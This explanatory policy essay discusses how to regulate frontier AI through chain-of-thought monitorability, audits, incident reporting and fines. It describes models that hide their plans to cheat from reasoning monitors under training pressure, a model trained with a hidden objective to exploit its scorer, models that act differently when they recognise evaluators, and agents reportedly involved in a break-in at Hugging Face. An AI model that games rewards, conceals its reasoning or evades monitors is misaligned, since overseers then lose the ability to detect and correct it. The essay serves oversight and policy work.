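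*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls legal compliance a "lower bound", and the law leaves out much of what good behaviour requires. For example, the agent that read its user's bank activity to budget a trip may have broken no law, but the user may never have wanted it to look. It is also unclear which law applies when the user, the server and the person affected are in three different countries. Some laws require censorship, and the paper's argument from legitimacy covers only democracies under the rule of law.

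Intent is another difficulty, as it is under the California and New York statutes. The code partly avoids this difficulty because its standard for lawlessness, "reasonable regard", is closer to negligence, which a court judges by comparing conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

Much of the law also binds companies rather than their models. The EU AI Act, for instance, makes the provider responsible for designing its system so that people know they are dealing with AI, even though the model makes the disclosure. Rhodes and Singer estimated the share of rules in each kind of document that a model could itself keep or break in a single response or action. It was 68.0% for the two developers' specifications, 32.3% for laws on AI transparency and 25.4% for financial conduct rules. They didn't include laws against theft and fraud, which would probably be easier to turn into rules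 for models because they address individuals.

A tester could give an agent tasks in which the quickest method is illegal and a lawful one also works, then count how often the agent chooses the illegal one. Such a test could cover one compulsory clause in a specification. It couldn't replace the specification, because most of what users want from a model has little to do with the law.

### Why graders should not see the reasoning

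A specification describes how a model should behave, but behavioural tests miss what the model does when nobody is testing it. Readable reasoning gives a monitor a second source of evidence. In AISI's simulations, it helped distinguish a model that held back from an attack because it would do harm from one that held back because of practical obstacles.

The obvious way to use this evidence in training would be to penalise a model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. Unfortunately, this can teach the model to leave the plan out. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a coding test and loses one point if a grader finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and cheating always works, the average rewards are:

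- honest work: 0.4
- cheating with the plan written down: 1 − 1 = 0
- cheating without writing it down: 1

Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more likely, and here that behaviour is cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because a model that cheats this way never incurs it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) reports this effect in an OpenAI experiment. Under strong training pressure on its reasoning, the model kept cheating and hid its intent.

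Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. The training software passes on only the answer or action, so no reward depends directly on the reasoning. This protection is only partial. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look respectable may affect the reasoning too. Long training can also make the reasoning terse or strange because nothing rewards clarity.

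Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of oversight a fragile opportunity. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers should then publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The paper doesn't claim that monitoring catches everything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* is more sceptical and says such methods are often unreliable guides to why a model produced an output.

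### Measuring monitorability

In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased. This matters more than it would for a weak model, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards on Astra's Critical cyber capability.

To measure monitorability, testers need cases in which they know what the model did. For example, they can slip a hint into a question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and then check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it did. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, combined two rates in one score:

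score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases left alone

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that flags 90% of bad cases and leaves 99% of good ones alone scores 0.89. But even the second monitor could create a lot of work. If a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, a million tasks contain 100 bad cases. The monitor would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

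The score also depends on the monitor. A better monitor raises it even if the model hasn't changed, so a regulator would have to use the same monitor for old and new models. The test cases matter as well, because a model's reasoning may mention a simple hint but include little about a more serious plan, particularly if the model recognises the test.

A model that needs less written reasoning leaves less of it for others to read. Astra, for example, achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none". The benchmark tests puzzle games rather than cyberattacks, but the result suggests that regulators shouldn't assume a capable model must write out its reasoning to do something difficult.

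### A rule on training or a rule on results

The EU code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an emerging safety measure, but doesn't require the chain of thought to be readable. Measure 7.5 gives reasoning that has become "less legible by humans" as an example of information for the Model Report. A signatory with a model like Astra would therefore have good reason to tell the AI Office, but the code doesn't specify what should happen next.

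A prescriptive rule on training practice would forbid graders to see the model's reasoning. An inspector could check compliance by sampling the graders' inputs. But a developer could obey the rule and still produce a model that nobody can monitor. The rule might also block useful training, such as rewarding a model for reasoning in one language, so it would need an exception for training that keeps reasoning legible.

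A rule on measured monitorability addresses the result, which is what the public cares about. Its weakness is that developers would have a reason to train for the score, and a model could learn to write reasoning that satisfies the test monitor. The rule on training practice helps to prevent exactly that, so the two work better together:

*A developer shall not make any training reward depend on the content of a model's reasoning, except to keep it legible, and shall keep records of what its graders received. Before release, it shall publish the model's monitorability on the agency's test, beside its previous model's result. If the result has fallen by more than the stated margin, the developer shall restrict the model's permissions until it shows that another control detects the same test cases.*

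The agency would still have to choose the margin, with little evidence to base it on. Restricting permissions is milder than banning release, and a ban could make a developer reluctant to look for a decline or to report one as openly as OpenAI did. Restricting permissions also suits a model that may behave well but has become harder to check.

The draft allows a model to do part of its reasoning in internal numbers that never become text, provided another method, such as reading the model's internal activations, catches the same cases that readable reasoning would. A stricter law could require every model to reason in ordinary language. That would be simple to understand, but it could lock developers into one architecture when other designs may turn out to be cheaper or more capable. It would also remove the incentive to find ways of inspecting those designs. For now, the draft's condition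 may be close to a ban in practice, because the developer would have to prove that the substitute works. This seems a reasonable burden for a developer that chooses to give up a form of oversight it already has.

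## Independent checks and penalties

A developer that replaced readable reasoning with another control would have to prove that the control worked, and someone outside the company would have to judge the proof. Outsiders can do three separate jobs: test the model, audit whether the developer followed its own framework, and decide whether the framework is good enough.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, the company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. A tester could measure how far monitorability had fallen, and an auditor could check whether OpenAI's framework allowed the release. OpenAI might pass both checks even if it was unwise to rely on the alignment of a model that was getting harder to monitor.

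The main schemes of 2025 and 2026 give outsiders different jobs, but in all of them the developer chooses the outsider.

| Scheme | The outsider's main job | Who pays | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Testing the model | Not specified, presumably the developer | For signatories, with exceptions |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Auditing compliance | The developer | For large developers |
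| California, from 2028 | Assessing risks or auditing compliance | Usually the developer | No |
| White House accord | Checking that internal controls work | Presumably the developer | No |

### External evaluators under the EU code

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires a signatory to run its own tests and also have independent evaluators test the model during the full risk assessment before release. The evaluators must know the risk they are testing for, have experience of testing models and keep their own systems secure. The signatory must give them the same standard of access as its own team.

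A developer that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered poor terms.

Measure 3.5 covers the period after release. The developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, that version's chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't train its models on their tests without permission. It also can't retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally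 can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This right is fairly strong because evaluators can publish embarrassing findings without the developer's consent.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator that earned nearly all its income from one developer would presumably fail this test, but the code doesn't specify how large a share is too much.

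The developer does the other two jobs itself in its yearly review of the framework, which assesses "adequacy" and "adherence" separately. The review must cover every departure from the framework and the reasons for it. External assurance is required only "as appropriate". Since the code already separates the two questions, a future version could have an outside auditor assess adherence without much redrafting. For now, an outsider judges adequacy only if the AI Office decides to.

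### The annual audit in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's July 2026 statute as the third of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit. Many of the statute's other duties come from those two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

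Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its section on frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

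The audit therefore mostly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If a developer had promised only to assess each model "case by case" and had done so, the auditor would have to pass it. The same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor could compare a published claim that a safeguard works with the internal test results. Incident reporting comes under a different section, so a late report wouldn't count against the developer in the audit unless it also breached the framework.

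The developer must give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, but it may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits could be a serious obstacle because the act also requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally expect an auditor to keep enough records for someone else to check her reasoning. The act doesn't expressly give her access to the model or the staff.

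The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they may see less than the auditor the developer hired.

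Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a harsh report, and auditors will know this when they write their reports.

### Voluntary audits in California and at the White House

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for auditors, called "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation, which must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. Designated auditors may accept market-rate payment from that company, but not payment that depends on the result.

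*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, presents the law as a sign that California is leading in assessing AI risks. But the law expressly doesn't require developers to hire an independent organisation to audit their systems. The main incentive to hire one is that a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Organisations that apply to do these audits propose their own benchmarks and methods. They could compete for customers by being lenient, although the agency must set up a procedure for suspending those that don't follow appropriate standards.

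A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit after that date without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

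California will regulate auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits without keeping its own register of auditors. Regulating auditors first gives the profession time to grow, but California may end up with a well-run register that few developers use.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even looser. The National Law Review describes it as a one-page document signed by President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. The controls are meant to monitor "alignment" as well as capabilities during training and deployment, whereas the standard for the Illinois audit doesn't use the word.

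The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test methods, and no duty to publish results. An auditor can report that a developer's controls work "as intended", but the developer decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed its monitoring to catch only attacks on its own servers, the monitoring could work as intended and still miss an attack on someone else.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It argues that a public promise could give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act against a company that breaks it. Those grounds would not apply to a new developer that never signed. Cato also argues that letting companies choose unlicensed auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing. But it points out that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", what the penalties might be, or whether a good audit protects a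 company from government action.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in frontier AI companies, partly to verify that an agreed slowdown was real. Anthropic offered to give these evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

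Embedded evaluators could in principle do all three jobs, and they might notice problems much earlier than an annual auditor. For example, an evaluator working at OpenAI's office might have heard about the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and asked why the tests were continuing.

Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. This seems too strict, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would be dangerous to publish. It would be better to let the company redact the public version while a regulator receives the whole report.

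A company can also withdraw a voluntary offer. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If the EU employed those teams, they wouldn't depend on the developer for their pay or for permission to stay.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. With "white-box" access to weights and activations, they can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal processing and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper reviews methods and doesn't measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

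*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence from an exercise at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, which was to do whatever the scoring system used in its training would reward, even where that system was mistaken. For example, the model had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed.

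The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the sample was only four teams. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, the team with the least access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The training data was also unusually revealing, because the researchers had taught the model about the scorer's flaws through documents they wrote for the purpose. The training data of a model that became misaligned by accident might contain no such documents.

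Anthropic later gave AI agents the same puzzle. The agents could question the model and examine its internals, but a single investigation found the answer only 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. Good access therefore doesn't guarantee that an investigation will find a problem, even when one exists.

Access to the model matters most for testing it, but an auditor checking adherence needs logs, alerts, minutes and people who can explain them. She could not have learned from the weights of OpenAI's models that staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Chiodo similarly says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Illinois act would be stronger if it gave auditors a right to interview staff. It does protect employees who handle critical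 safety incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

Even if a tester has full access, the model may recognise her and change its behaviour. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but the models tended to reason longer and answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do so visibly. External evaluators should therefore run some tests as ordinary users, which requires the developer to give them accounts that don't bear their organisation's name.

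Giving more people access to the weights increases the risk that someone will leak them. Under the EU code, developers are to take this risk into account and secure the evaluations accordingly. Having auditors work on the developer's premises is a sensible compromise for tests on the weights, but it is a much weaker reason to stop them taking notes about meetings.

### Incident reports

Between audits, regulators rely on developers to report what goes wrong. Illinois sets the same reporting deadlines as New York. The EU code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and less time for the most serious incidents.

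Developers file the EU report in stages. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include the root cause, such as which outputs led to the harm and which safeguards failed. Staged reporting is sensible because a developer can report an incident within days but may need weeks to find the cause.

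The EU code's reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so the five-day deadline for cyberattacks would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August. If a developer doesn't read its logs and so never learns of an incident, the deadline never starts. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but those states don't require developers to look for incidents either.

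An audit could close this gap. The auditor would search a sample of old logs for incidents and compare her own list with the developer's reports. If she found incidents the developer had missed, the regulator would learn that the developer's monitoring was poor, even if every report had arrived on time.

Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents. The state must review developers' reports but only has to consider reviewing the public's. From 2029, it will publish anonymised totals each year. These could help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but an annual total is of little use to a company that already has the same problem, such as a faulty sandbox, and needs to fix it now.

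### What a breach costs

The EU has the widest range of sanctions. The AI Office can investigate developers, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office needs the staff to use these powers.

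Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the cap is 3%, which is about 11 days' revenue.

In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Such a developer would lose far more by delaying a profitable model for a week than by paying the fine. The total could be higher if a court counted each misleading statement or missed report as a separate violation, but the act has no rule for counting them.

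From 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The penalty for not filing is a modest $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so in practice the rule is closer to a registration requirement than a licence.

Small fines can still have some effect, because a court finding that a developer had lied about its safety practices would interest customers, investors and other regulators. But a company that had already decided lying was worth the damage to its reputation wouldn't change its mind over a $1 million fine.

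### Enforcement so far

By November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information about their recent safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur news report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

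These are good questions for all three jobs, and the last is directly about alignment. But the companies are still reporting on themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

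It is too early to call the questions weak enforcement, because the AI Office had held these powers for less than four months and a regulator that restricted a model before understanding the facts would probably lose in court. Whether the Office checks any of the answers will be a better test of its enforcement.

The UK can't take even this first step on its own authority. AISI has some of the best evaluators in the world and has had unusually deep access, including to Astra with its cyber filters off, but it depends on developers agreeing. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, days before Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. AISI had no power to demand the model, order a delay or impose a fine. The AI Office could have requested access under Article 92 and fined the company for refusing, though developers don't have to consult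 it before every release either. A country in the UK's position will learn least about models whose developers have something to hide.

### Scarce, captured or falsely reassuring auditors

Krywko writes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and few people could carry one out. Chiodo thinks an audit team must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. If each team needs 15 specialists and there are 15 developers to audit, that makes 225 specialists. That isn't many, but the same people could work for the developers. Dividing the work could ease the shortage. An experienced financial or safety auditor can check approvals, deadlines and records with a little technical help, leaving the specialists to test models and judge whether safeguards are adequate.

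Auditors may also become too close to the companies they audit. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people they like. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly would help, but it would also replace them just as they have learned how the company works.

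Money is probably the larger problem, and there is good evidence of this from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

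The Gujarat results may not fully apply to AI companies, because an audit of a framework has no physical measurement to recheck, such as a factory's smokestack reading. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone made the difference. It is still a strong reason to doubt the Cato Institute's preference for letting companies choose their own auditors. Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat design without a new source of money, because it already charges large developers for the cost of running the act and could pay auditors from the same fees.

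A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers seriously breach their frameworks, and that auditors catch 60% of the breaches and never raise a false alarm. They would issue 88 clean reports, of which 8 would be wrong, so a developer with a clean report would have a 9% chance of being in breach. If captured auditors caught only 20% of the breaches, the public would see 96 clean reports, of which 16 would be wrong. A developer with a clean report would then have a 17% chance of being in breach, only slightly below the 20% chance before the audit.

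The usual reply is that an imperfect audit still finds some breaches and forces companies to keep records, which is true in both cases. It is a good argument for having audits, but not for letting a developer advertise the result as proof of safety. A stronger rule might read:

*Each year the agency shall appoint an auditor from its register and pay her from fees it charges developers. She shall have access to the model, the logs and the staff, and shall send the agency her full report. She shall state separately what she tested, whether the developer followed its framework, and whether the framework meets the agency's published criteria. The agency shall recheck a sample of her findings.*

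An agency could write most of this now and enforce it with a fine that grows with revenue. The published criteria would be harder to write. For security or record-keeping, the agency could borrow criteria from other industries. For alignment, it would have to start with narrow ones, such as whether the developer investigates every case in which an agent exceeds its authority. A framework could meet all of these criteria and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include.

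## Writing rules for failures that are not yet understood

If lawmakers can't list every way a model may misbehave, they can either wait until researchers understand more or write rules that work without a complete list. There are serious arguments for both.

### The argument for waiting

A defender of waiting might reason like this:

1. A good rule needs a known failure and a valid way to measure it.
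2. Alignment research doesn't yet offer either.
3. A rule written now would therefore make today's poor practice compulsory or give the public false assurance.
4. Both results are worse than a few more years without a rule.

Numerical limits on how a model behaves need a known failure and a valid measure, but not every rule does. Airliners have to carry flight recorders, which are useful because nobody knows what will cause the next crash. A duty to keep complete logs of what an agent does is useful for the same reason.

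Alignment researchers have documented agents that exceed their authority, and they can compare models on the same tasks. Test scores are only weakly linked to how models behave in real use, which is a good reason not to set a pass mark, but not a reason to avoid requiring logging or incident reports.

Some evidence supports the worry that rules could lock in poor practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 because the framework had become outdated. If a legislature had copied the old version into a statute, developers would have had to keep following rules that OpenAI itself had abandoned. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by leaving technical detail to an agency. False assurance is harder to avoid, but companies already publish favourable test results without any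 rule, so waiting to regulate wouldn't prevent it.

The last step is sound only if waiting will produce the missing knowledge. Much of that knowledge is in developers' logs and incident files, and developers have little reason to share all of it voluntarily. Lawmakers who waited three years without requiring reports might know little more at the end.

### The argument for acting early

The argument for writing rules early starts from harms that nobody can undo. If an agent copies a model's weights onto the internet, or people lose the ability to shut a model down, a rule passed afterwards comes too late. Institutions also take a long time to build. Drafting the EU code took nine months, even with a statute to work from, and the AI Office couldn't enforce the rules until about a year after that. Frontier models improve within months. If lawmakers wait for conclusive evidence of danger, they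 may have no inspectors, tests or legal powers when it arrives.

How much risk waiting adds depends on how well an early rule would work. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1% a year, or about 5% over five years. If an early rule would prevent half of such disasters, waiting five years adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk. If it would prevent only one in fifty, waiting adds 0.1 points, and the damage from a bad rule could easily be greater. Nobody knows the real annual chance, and the break-ins of 2026 don't establish it, because none caused harm on that scale.

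David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and resigned in 2026, thinks companies can no longer safely learn from failures as they go. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. He objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. But much of what we know about aviation safety came from crashes, so regulators probably can't avoid trial and error altogether, though they can try to keep each error small.

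The point about institutions is the strongest part of the argument for acting early. It supports hiring inspectors, developing tests and opening reporting channels now, but gives much less support to any particular limit on how models behave, since a legislature may also take years to remove a bad one. The European Commission's code leans towards early action. One of its recitals endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and signatories therefore have to consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks.

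### Do early rules protect the largest companies?

Early rules could also entrench the companies already ahead. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements and "meaningful action over policy perfection". A large company that asks for regulation may hope the rules will burden smaller rivals.

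Fixed costs could cause this. If compliance costs $10 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Costs that grow with use are less of a problem. For example, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A rival with a tenth of the activity would need roughly a tenth of the extra computing power.

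Large companies may also influence the content of the rules. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. If a law then required "industry standards", the three companies would in effect have written part of that law.

The objection is weaker for rules that cover only frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to document it. The EU code also lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and give one board member the oversight that a larger company would give to a committee. This is a good kind of exemption because it reduces administration without weakening the safeguards. Whatever OpenAI's motives, lawmakers would learn more by checking which companies could comply with a proposed rule than by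 asking who proposed it.

### The evidence dilemma

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others calls the choice between waiting and acting an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report proposes "trust but verify", an approach first set out in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Governments trust developers to design their own risk management, because developers have much of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies verify the developers' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later. The report treats California's SB 53 as a first step toward this approach.

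This is a sensible answer, because governments can require evidence before they know what limits to set. But so far California relies more on trust than on verification, since its law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The report acknowledges that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Incident reporting has a serious gap, since SB 53 may not cover even a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. A law meant to produce evidence should require developers to report many more incidents than it punishes.

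### Clauses that don't need a list of failures

Drafters can write a rule so that developers' duties change as knowledge improves. The EU code has several such clauses.

A state-of-the-art clause requires developers to use the best methods available at the time. The code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories must meet this standard in model evaluations, risk modeling and risk estimation. According to a recital, a less advanced method may be enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk. If researchers published a much better test for sandbagging, the standard would rise without any change to the code's text.

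The clause has no force if nobody decides which methods count as the forefront. A developer can cite whichever paper supports its existing method, and the best method may be a competitor's secret. Signatories must, however, record why they chose a method and show that record to the AI Office on request, which gives an inspector something to challenge. The Office could strengthen the clause by regularly publishing a list of methods it no longer accepts. Even then, the best available test may be a poor one, so a developer could comply fully and still know little about its model.

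A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable and the level at which the developer must act. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous once it completes 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. If earlier tests underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points, and the developer expects the model to improve by 5 points before the next test, the developer should act once the model completes 30%. The code requires a margin that accounts for such errors, later improvements and safeguards that may fail.

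But the code doesn't set a minimum size for the margin. A developer could raise its limit from 50% to 70%, subtract the same 20 points and carry on as before. The developer's estimate of past errors may also be too low, since the choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A margin on a hacking test also doesn't protect against failures that the test doesn't measure.

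The clause most directly aimed at unknown failures requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". For example, a tester might give an agent a week of ordinary work and read the whole log without deciding beforehand what counts as a failure.

The code doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough, so a developer could comply by asking an employee to chat with the model for an afternoon. A better rule would set the testers' resources, for example five people with ten weeks and full access. The developer could then compare the testers' findings with what users report in the first month after release. If users keep finding behaviour that the testers missed, the next model needs more testing. The rule should also cover groups of agents, because tests of one agent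 at a time can't show what a thousand agents will do together.

### Reassessment, review dates and incident reports

Some clauses require developers to reassess a model. Under the code, signatories choose what triggers lighter tests, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or new access to tools. They must also update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their reasons for accepting a risk have been "materially undermined". This might happen because the model has new tools or a similar model has caused an incident. A developer that changes the model deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

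A developer can avoid these duties by changing a model in small steps. If each of five updates raises the success rate on a dangerous task by 3 points, the developer might call each one immaterial, even though they add up to 15 points. The rule should require developers to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. For changes the developer didn't make, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. It should specify a number of days instead.

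A review with a fixed date is due even if nobody has noticed a change. The code requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including when a more capable model is due within a month. This exception avoids duplicate work, but the code doesn't specify what happens if the new model is late, so a developer that kept expecting to launch within a month could keep postponing the update.

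The code needs regular review too. Its drafters proposed this, with emergency updates only in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews. They also warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI development, and recommended a unit to do so. Without one, a scheduled review could still miss the failures that matter. A legislature can add pressure with a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, but political deadlock might then cause a good rule to lapse.

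Incident reports can show reviewers which failures the rules have missed. Near misses may be even more useful, because they are more common and reviewers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and doesn't require a separate report for each one. The AI Office might learn of a near miss only if the developer connects it to a serious incident or decides that it undermines the Model Report.

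A company can also ignore its own employees' warnings. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests (reproduced in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. An agency could make warnings harder to ignore by requiring a quarterly list of near misses and staff warnings, with the company's response to each. It would have to avoid punishing companies for long lists, since that would give them a reason to leave items out.

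### Safety cases and the burden of proof

All these clauses leave the developer to decide whether the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. In a safety case, the developer sets out that reasoning so that someone else can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, an argument connecting the two, and the assumptions on which the argument depends.

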